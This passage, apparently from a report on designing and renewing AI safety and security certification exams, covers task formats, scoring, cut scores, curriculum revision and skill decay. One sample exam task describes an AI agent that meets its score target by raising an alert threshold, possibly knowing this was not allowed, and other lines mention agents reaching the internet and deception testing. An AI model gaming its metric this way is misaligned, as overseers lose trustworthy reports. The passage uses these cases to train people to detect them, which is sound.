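| Case review | Moderate to write; experts have to mark it | Moderate, if markers agree on what counts as a good answer | Good for judgement, but somebody else has gathered the evidence |
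| Oral questioning | Needs examiners for every candidate | Low unless examiners ask set questions and mark separately | Good for explaining a decision or disagreeing with a manager |

The largest difference in cost between exam formats is in marking. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on every answer, marking four tasks from each of 3,000 candidates takes 8,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year. A program could mark many practical tasks instead, because the examiners put the faults in the system themselves and know what it should do once repaired.

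Some security examinations already include practical work. SecAI+ mixes multiple-choice and performance-based questions, but it allows 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, so none can involve a long investigation. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) describes several hands-on AI examinations from GIAC, a security certification body. One, for engineers who secure AI systems, allows two hours for 54 questions, or a little over two minutes each. That is enough time to find one wrong setting, but a practitioner may need a day to work out why an agent behaved strangely.

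### Examining people who work with AI

AI models can now answer most written examination questions, so an unsupervised written test is weak evidence of a candidate's competence. ACM set up a task force on programming assessment when AI coding tools could match beginning students on typical exercises, and the tools have since become far more capable. Telling candidates not to use AI is not enough, since many of the people Shen and Tamkin told not to use it did so anyway.

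Holding the examination in a supervised room, on the examiner's own computers, solves most of this problem. This format suits testing the knowledge practitioners need to notice when an AI tool is wrong. Supervision by webcam is cheaper and helps candidates who live far from a test centre, but a camera can miss a second screen or an earpiece. Korinchak reports that ISACA lets AAISM candidates choose either. A supervised room is probably worth the extra cost for a licence that people need in order to work.

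Banning AI makes the practical part of an examination less realistic, because practitioners use AI every day. Examiners could allow it, but should give every candidate the same model, time and computing budget so that those with more expensive subscriptions don't have an advantage. They should also have the model attempt each task alone, because a task on which it gets full marks shows only that a candidate can copy the model's answer.

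Suppose an agent has written a program with ten planted faults, and the examiners' model finds six of them by itself. A candidate who reports the same six has added nothing. A candidate who reports eight has found exactly two that the model missed only if she kept all six of its correct warnings. Examiners should therefore record how many of the model's correct warnings each candidate kept and how many faults she found that the model missed.

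Examiners should also include some faultless work, or candidates could do well by rejecting everything. A simple score is the share of faulty programs rejected minus the share of sound programs rejected. If there are six faulty programs and four sound ones, a candidate who rejects all ten gets 6/6 − 4/4 = 0. One who rejects five of the faulty programs and one of the sound ones gets 5/6 − 1/4, or about 0.58. For a system that suggests drug doses, examiners might penalise a missed fault more heavily than a false alarm.

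Tasks like these will become easier as models improve, so a task that the model could not solve during the pilot may be useless a few months later. AI can produce new versions quickly, which also makes leaked questions less valuable. But the versions may differ in difficulty, so somebody has to check that they are equally hard before they count towards anyone's score.

### One task for each subject

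Each of the following tasks would take 15 minutes to an hour. All use invented hospital data, and candidates may use the AI model provided.

**Security.** The candidate gets access to a test environment for an AI agent, along with a diagram that wrongly shows no outside connection. The logging service can reach the internet, and an old account can still edit patients' records. She has to find and fix both problems. A program then checks that the agent can't reach the internet or change a record, and that it can still do its job. Someone who disconnects everything would fail the last check.

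**Verifiability.** An exam question might describe a supplier that claims fewer than 1 in 500 of its model's answers contain a wrong dose, and submits 2,000 trials without an error. If the trials were independent, they would support an upper limit of about 1 in 667. But the logs contain only 400 different questions, each run five times with identical answers. The candidate should notice this, calculate that the evidence supports a limit of only about 1 in 133, and request the right additional tests. A program can mark her calculation, but a person has to judge her choice of tests.

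To test transparency, examiners give the candidate a ten-page test report on a model and ask her to write 200 words for hospitals that may buy it. Page seven shows that the model makes three times as many mistakes with patients over 80. The report also gives the exact wording of an attack that the supplier hasn't yet blocked. She should report the mistakes with their figures, leave out the wording of the attack, and tell readers that she has withheld something and why.

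**Misalignment.** An agent manages a hospital's computer alerts and gets a higher score when fewer are open. The candidate receives records of 12 runs. In three of them, the agent met its target by raising the threshold for an alert instead of fixing the faults. She has to find those runs, give two possible explanations for the agent's behaviour and design a test to tell them apart. For example, the agent may have misunderstood which settings it could change, or it may have known that it wasn't allowed to change the threshold and done so anyway because this raised its score. The markers should reward her reasoning whether or not she is worried about AI, as with the question about the booking agent.

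Examiners could follow the last task with five minutes of oral questioning, in which one of them plays a manager who wants to release the agent today. This would show whether the candidate can defend her findings, but not whether she would do so if her job were at risk.

### The pilot

A pilot examination is mainly a test of the questions. For each question, the examiners compare candidates who scored in the top quarter on the whole examination with those in the bottom quarter. If 85 per cent of the top quarter and 45 per cent of the bottom quarter answer correctly, the question separates strong candidates from weak ones well. If the figures are 60 and 72 per cent, the weaker candidates are doing better, and the wording may be misleading or the official answer may be wrong.

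ISC2's target of 3,000 people is large enough for this. If 60 per cent of them answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with about 18 points for a pilot of 30. The margin will be wider if ISC2 divides the volunteers among several versions of the examination. Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, said the pilot should provide evidence on whether the test measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly".

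Examiners can check whether a question is fair by comparing how AI engineers and security specialists with the same total mark did on it. If one group did much worse, the question may depend on jargon from the other group's work. ISC2 will have too few AI engineers for this comparison if most of its volunteers come from security.

A pilot in December and a launch in January would leave only a few weeks to study the results, replace bad questions and set the cut score. Poireault says the launch depends on the pilot's success. ISC2 should be willing to delay the launch.

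### Setting the cut score

The cut score is the lowest passing mark. In the Angoff method, judges consider a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that she would answer each question correctly. The sum of the estimates is the cut score. If a board instead passed the best 70 per cent of candidates, whether someone passed would depend on who else sat the examination that day.

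| Question | One judge's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 out of 5 (70%) |

A board would average the estimates of many judges. For example, if three judges estimate 64, 70 and 76 per cent, the average is 70, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Twelve judges with the same spread would reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points. The judges usually discuss their estimates and then revise them.

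Experts easily forget how hard a question once was for them, so the judges should compare their estimates with pilot results. If they expected 90 per cent of barely competent candidates to answer correctly, but only 55 per cent of everyone in the pilot did, they should reconsider their estimate. They shouldn't just copy the pilot figures, because the volunteers may have studied less than later candidates will.

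Pass marks do not show which examination is stricter. Korinchak lists pass marks of 65, 67 and 70 per cent for three of GIAC's AI examinations, but the one with the lowest mark may have the hardest questions. CompTIA requires 600 on a scale from 100 to 900, but this does not mean that a candidate must answer two thirds of the questions correctly. Examiners use such scales so that passing requires the same ability whether a candidate gets an easy or a hard version of the examination.

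A single total also lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another. If isolating a test is worth 10 marks out of 100 and the cut score is 70, someone can get no marks for isolation and still pass with 78 per cent of the remaining marks. The board could require a minimum mark on the few skills that matter most, but it would need enough questions on each, or careful candidates would fail over one slip.

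### Candidates close to the line

The five-question example has no half marks, so the board must set the pass mark at 3 or 4. If the judge's estimates are right and the answers are independent, a barely competent candidate has an 85 per cent chance of reaching 3 and a 52 per cent chance of reaching 4. A longer examination separates candidates better. The next table assumes 100 questions with the same mix of difficulty, and a weaker candidate whose chance of answering each one correctly is ten percentage points lower than the barely competent candidate's.

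| Cut score | Barely competent candidates who pass | Weaker candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 85% | 12% |
| 70 | 55% | 2% |
| 74 | 21% | 0.2% |

The standard Angoff cut score of 70 fails almost half of the people whom the judges consider just good enough to pass. A board could lower the cut score to 66 for people who build shopping assistants and keep it at 70 or higher for those who work on the most dangerous systems.

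Practical tasks make consistency harder to achieve. A candidate may do well on the sandbox because she once fixed a similar fault, then do badly on the dosing logs. If *r* is the average correlation between marks on two tasks, the reliability of an examination with *k* tasks is

*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where 1 would mean perfectly consistent marks. With a correlation of 0.2, the four tasks above would have a reliability of only 0.5. The examiners would need 16 tasks to reach 0.8, a common minimum for important decisions. At 15 minutes each, those would take four hours, which is reasonable for a licence but long for a voluntary certificate.

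An examination could save marking time by starting with a supervised multiple-choice paper and giving the practical tasks only to those who pass it. This would exclude a self-taught developer who can find real faults but doesn't know the official terms, so the paper should avoid unnecessary jargon and have a fairly low pass mark.

### What a pass would justify

A validity argument explains why an examination result supports a particular decision. Suppose a hospital wants to let anyone who passes ISC2's examination secure its AI systems. It has to assume that the marks are accurate, that other questions would have given a similar result, that the questions resemble the work, and that people who pass do the work more safely than people who fail. The pilot can support the first two assumptions, and the job task analysis can support the third. Supporting the last requires records of what people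 do after the examination. In medicine, such records show a real but modest link between examination results and later work.

ISC2's experience rule requires four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the examination's domains. But holders of CISSP, ISC2's best-known security credential, or any of five other credentials can substitute that credential for the whole requirement, so someone could qualify without ever having worked on an AI system. The rule would also exclude an engineer who has spent ten years testing models but never held a security job, even though ISC2's chief executive said the credential could appeal to AI professionals too, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026).

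Some issuers claim more for their credentials than an examination can show. The IAPP says its credential demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in AI systems. Nobody can ensure the safety of a large model, and an examination on principles and laws can show only that the holder understands them. ISC2 expects its certification to influence hiring and careers (*Q and A Advancing AI Security Together*, 2026), so employers also need to know what it leaves out. Judging by its outline, a pass might reasonably help a hospital choose someone to control an agent's access to records, but it would be a poor reason to put that person in charge of testing the agent for deception.

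An issuer could make this clearer by printing separate results on the certificate. The hospital might then see that a developer had secured the sandbox and caught the repeated trials in the dosing logs, but missed two of the three runs in which the agent changed its alert threshold. The hospital could let her set up the next test and ask a colleague to read the agent's records.

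## How often to renew teaching material and qualifications

If the hospital's developer passes an excellent safety examination in 2027, some of what she learned will probably be out of date by 2030, and she will have forgotten some of the rest. In Healio's *'That criticism was justified'* (2024), Furman McDonald, who heads ABIM, gives the same two reasons for retesting doctors. When the field changes, every practitioner needs new material, while forgetting calls for more practice of old material, mainly for people who haven't been using it.

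### How computing guidelines have kept up

ACM's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024) traces the guidelines for computer science degrees back to 1968. New editions followed in 1978, 1991, 2001, 2008, 2013 and 2023, at intervals of five to thirteen years.

Eaton and Epstein had to write AI guidelines that would last about ten years. In the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, large language models and other generative models came into wide use, and the committee had to add them to the required core. When AAAI members saw a near-final version in October 2023, some complained that it neglected classical AI, and others said it looked archaic.

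The committee required the essential techniques and let instructors choose current applications. This keeps the guidelines from going out of date quickly, but every instructor then has to judge which advances matter. That is hard for someone who teaches machine learning but has never followed safety research.

The committee also tried to predict how generative AI would affect each area of the degree. ACM's *Generative AI and the Curriculum* (2024) suggested that AI might get better at proving programs correct, which it has. It also said that AI could write simple programs but that the user would still be responsible for checking them. The advice about checking is still good, but the description of what AI could write was soon out of date, since coding agents now write most of the code at some AI companies.

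In February 2026, two years after the CS2023 curriculum guidelines came out, some of their designers met at a computing education conference to discuss what they would change, covering content, teaching methods, assessment and policies. In the abstract of *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI*, Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026) admit that in 2023 they "could at best speculate" about the technology's effects. By the time of the conference, people had downloaded the guidelines more than 300,000 times, so many departments may be planning courses around guesses that the designers wanted to revisit.

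ACM's longer-term answer is a "living curriculum". A task force of about ten people now revises each set of guidelines, which ACM considers too slow and too costly. Under the new model, anyone could suggest changes on a shared platform, moderators would review them, and ACM would release a fixed version from time to time. Accreditors and textbook authors need fixed versions so they know which guidelines they are following.

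In *CS2023*, published in Communications of the ACM, the chairs of ACM's Education Board cite the arrival of generative AI as a reason for more frequent updates. But setting up a faster process has been slow. The idea came up in August 2023, and the task force got a chair a year later (Miller and Morrison, 2024, *FY24 ACM Education Board and Education Advisory Committee Annual Report*). Clear and Kumar (2025) presented the project at a conference in Botswana in October 2025.

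Letting anyone suggest changes would probably bring AI safety into the guidelines sooner than waiting for another ten-year cycle. It would also attract companies that want universities to teach their products, and campaigners on both sides of the dispute about misalignment, so the results would depend heavily on the moderators. Updating the guidelines faster would also do little for students whose department revises its courses once a decade.

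### Why one interval doesn't suit every topic

If a fifth of the still-current material in a course goes out of date each year, the share still current after *t* years is 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>, which is about 51 per cent after three years and 11 per cent after ten. The table also gives the average share that is current between revisions, assuming that material goes out of date gradually and each revision brings everything up to date.

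| Time between revisions | Still current just before the next revision | Average over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 90% |
| 3 years | 51% | 73% |
| 5 years | 33% | 60% |
| 10 years | 11% | 40% |

A department that switches from a ten-year cycle to a three-year one does about three times as much revision and raises the average from 40 to 73 per cent. Switching to yearly revision triples the work again but adds only 17 percentage points.

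However, topics do not all age at the same rate. Suppose half the course loses 2 per cent of its current material each year and the other half loses 38 per cent. The course as a whole still loses a fifth in the first year. After three years, 94 per cent of the slow half is current, but only 24 per cent of the fast half is. A department that revised everything at that point would spend half its effort on material that hardly needed it, and would already have taught outdated material in the other half for too long.

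| Topic | What changes | Reasonable time to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The method stays the same, though the list of attackers now includes the AI agent | Every five years |
| Statistics | A test of a given size will support the same claim in 2036 as today | Every five years |
| Structure of arguments | Students can still assess the case for misalignment risk one premise at a time, with newer evidence | Every five years |
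| Model behaviour | Newer Claude models took seriously harmful actions less often than an older one in the same simulated test | After each major release |
| Tools | AI systems became good at reproducing published research within fifteen months | Before each term |
| Law | The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to start | When the law changes |

Nobody has measured how quickly AI safety material goes out of date, so these intervals are only a starting point. Computing teachers, though, have long experience with changing tools. A former Stanford instructor recalls in *Generative AI and CS Education* (Communications of the ACM) that introductory courses moved from Pascal to C and then to object-oriented programming within a few years in the 1990s.

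Instructors can make revision easier by separating material that dates quickly from material that doesn't. The lecture on isolating a test might stay the same for years, while the incident that students analyse afterwards changes every autumn. Instructors should also date every claim about what models can do, as in "in November 2026, the best models could not do this". Without the date, students may not know to check the claim and may still believe it in 2030.

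### How quickly people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the best-known analysis of forgotten skills, combined studies that tested people just after training and again after a period without practice. People tested within a day had lost almost no skill. After more than a year, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations according to the paper's abstract, or 1.28 according to its detailed results. If scores are normally distributed, the lower figure means that the average person after that gap does worse than about 90 per cent of people who have just finished training.

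Only three of the 178 comparisons in the final analysis covered more than a year, so that figure is very uncertain. The average loss was larger after one to seven days (1.03 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), probably because different studies tested different tasks. About 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories, where people often learn an artificial task and have no reason to remember it.

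People also lost more on mental tasks (1.18 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.76), which is discouraging for a job like testing AI models. They lost slightly less when they had to recognise the right answer than when they had to recall it, so a multiple-choice renewal examination might miss some of what a practitioner has forgotten.

Research on training at work suggests a smaller loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* analysed 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps of more than a day, the average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. Training at work is closer to an AI practitioner's situation than most of the laboratory work, but these results do little to help a company choose between a six-month and a two-year interval.

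*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, estimates how fast skills fade. Without practice, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Designing a test for an AI model involves almost no physical skill, so these figures are at best a rough guide.

All three analyses concern skills that people have stopped using. The hospital's developer probably won't forget how to separate test data from training data if she does it every week. She is more likely to forget how to cancel an agent's access, because she may never have had to do it. Refresher training should therefore concentrate on rare tasks in which a mistake could do serious harm.

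### Pilots and reactor operators

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require people to rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face. These are the usual American rules:

| Practitioner | Formal renewal | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Private pilot | A review with an instructor every two years | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers |
| Airline captain | A proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator session about halfway between | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days |
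| Reactor operator | An operating test every year, a written examination every two years and a new licence every six | A minimum number of shifts each quarter |

Under the reactor operator's rules, the operating test checks what she can do, the written examination checks what she knows, and the shift requirement ensures that she is still doing the job. A single ten-year examination would combine all three. An operator who has missed too many shifts has to work under supervision before she can take charge again.

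AI companies could copy the operating test fairly easily. Twice a year, a team could practise stopping an agent that had reached the internet, cancelling its keys and saving the logs. But the team's procedures may change between drills, and someone will have to rewrite the exercise each time. Reactor operators can rehearse the same procedures many times because a reactor's controls may stay much the same for decades.

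### From one long examination to many short ones

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) has tried several approaches to renewing qualifications. Until 1990, its certificates lasted for life. Doctors certified after that had to renew every ten years. The traditional way to renew is to take a one-day examination of up to 240 questions, which lasts eight to ten hours.

Doctors objected to the cost and doubted that the examination was relevant. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* cites an estimate that renewal cost a general internist $23,607 over ten years, with a plausible range of about $5,400 to $66,000. The fee was $1,940 in 2014, so most of the estimate presumably reflects the doctors' time. Many felt they were memorising trivia to keep their jobs, because hospitals increasingly required a current certificate. Nearly 23,000 signed a petition against changes to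 the programme. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) adds that few doctors with lifetime certificates had chosen to renew, and that even leaders in the specialty seldom did.

In 2022, ABIM introduced an alternative. According to ABIM's *Your Assessment Options*, a doctor gets 30 questions every quarter for five years and has five minutes to answer each. She may look up anything but can't ask another person. She is told immediately whether each answer is right. ABIM decides after the fifth year whether she has passed.

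Medical Economics' *New route to MOC is a hit with doctors* (2024) reports that answering the short questions takes an average of four hours a year and no advance preparation. Doctors clearly prefer this format, since 85 per cent of those due for assessment in 2026 chose it, according to ABIM's *News and Notes* (2026).

Popularity does not show that patients are safer. ABIM calculates that 80,000 fewer older Americans would receive a low-value service each year if every general internist provided such services as rarely as the doctors who scored highest on the short questions. This comparison of good and bad scorers supports the questions as a measure, but it doesn't show that answering them improves anyone's practice. Another edition of ABIM's *News and Notes* reports that 99 per cent of the certificates due in 2025 met the assessment requirement. The programme therefore excludes very few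 people, so most of any benefit would have to come from what doctors learn.

### Whether renewal improves care

Two studies from 2014 tested the older ten-year requirement. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) used the 1990 rule change to compare 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who never had to. The two groups had trained at nearly the same time, so this comparison is fairer than one between doctors who chose to renew and doctors who refused.

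The researchers counted hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented. The rate rose in both groups, from about 37 to 61 per 1,000 patients a year. After adjustment, the increases differed by only 0.1 stays per 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). At the favourable end of that range, renewal would still have prevented only about 3 per cent of these stays. Annual costs per patient rose $167 less for patients of doctors who had to renew, a saving of about 2.5 per cent. That could mean less waste, but the study can't show whether patients also lost useful care.

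Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 doctors with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime ones at four medical centres for American veterans. They found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as controlling blood pressure and prescribing aspirin after a heart attack. The study was small and could easily have missed a useful difference on some measures.

Later research has not settled the question. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked renewal to better outcomes, 14 found no link and three linked it to worse ones. Many of the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) quotes the researchers behind the 1990 comparison, who think other measures of quality might show an effect and note that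 the programme has since become more continuous.

There is reasonable evidence that doctors with higher exam marks have slightly better patient outcomes, but little evidence that requiring doctors to renew their qualifications improves care. Renewal might help more in AI, because the field changes much faster than medicine. But an engineer who works with the newest models every day may keep up without a formal requirement.

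ABIM's doctors answer the short questions at home. If keeping an AI certificate depended on such questions, practitioners would have to answer at least some of them under supervision. A company could still use unsupervised questions for teaching, since nobody gains much by cheating on a quiz that has no consequences.

### Renewing AI certificates

Most issuers of AI and security certificates renew them through further study instead of another examination. Their usual terms are:

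| Issuer | How long a certificate lasts | How holders normally renew it |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP | Two years | 20 hours of further study |
| CompTIA | Three years | Further study, or a current examination |
| ISC2 | Three years | Further study each cycle, plus an annual fee |
| GIAC | Four years | 36 credits of further study, or the examination again |

Hours of study are a weak measure of learning, because a person can leave a webinar running while she answers her email. Counting hours also serves neither reason for renewal well, because a practitioner can collect 20 hours on topics she already knows and skip the law that changed last month and the emergency procedure she has never practised. An issuer could fix much of this by requiring a drill and a few specific hours each year, such as one on recent incidents and one on new rules.

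Issuers also have to update the examination itself. The IAPP reviews its outline every year, while CompTIA and ISC2 have typically revised their main security examinations about every three years. If a candidate passes just before a three-year-old outline changes and her certificate lasts three years, the outline she was tested on will be six years old when the certificate expires. If a fifth of the still-current material goes out of date each year, about 26 per cent of that outline would remain current by then.

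An issuer of AI certificates should therefore review the fast-changing part of its outline at least once a year and print the outline's version on each certificate. A hospital could then see that a developer passed the 2027 version and ask what she has learned since.

### Currency, cost and comparable scores

Frequent updates cost more because someone has to write and test the new questions. Over ten years, ABIM's quarterly format needs 1,200 questions for each doctor, compared with up to 240 for the traditional examination. A large specialty can spread this cost over more people. If each question costs $1,000 to write and a board needs 120 new ones a year, the annual cost per certificate holder is $12 in a specialty with 10,000 holders and $240 in one with 500.

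ABIM has this problem with its smallest specialties and did not offer them the quarterly questions at first. McDonald announced in *News and Notes* that ABIM will offer the questions in one of these specialties, the treatment of heart rhythm disorders, for 2027. An AI board would have the same problem if it wanted a separate examination for the few people who test models for deception, whose work also changes fastest.

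New questions also make scores harder to compare. Examiners usually check whether two versions are equally hard by including some of the same questions in both. If a board replaces a random fifth of its questions every year, versions one year apart share 80 per cent of their questions, but versions ten years apart share about 11 per cent. The board can still compare them indirectly by linking each year to the next. But if each link has an independent standard error of one mark, the standard error over ten links is √10, or about 3.2 marks. An error that large matters near the cut score, where a few marks decide whether many barely competent candidates pass.

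A board could avoid much of this by splitting the examination in two. A core paper on threat models, statistics and arguments would change slowly, so that its scores stayed comparable for years. A short supervised update on new models, tools and laws would change every year. Holders would either pass the update or repeat it, so it would not need to be exactly as hard each year. A hospital might then hire a developer with a core mark from 2027 and a pass in this year's update, and ask her to show in a drill that she can still shut down an agent.
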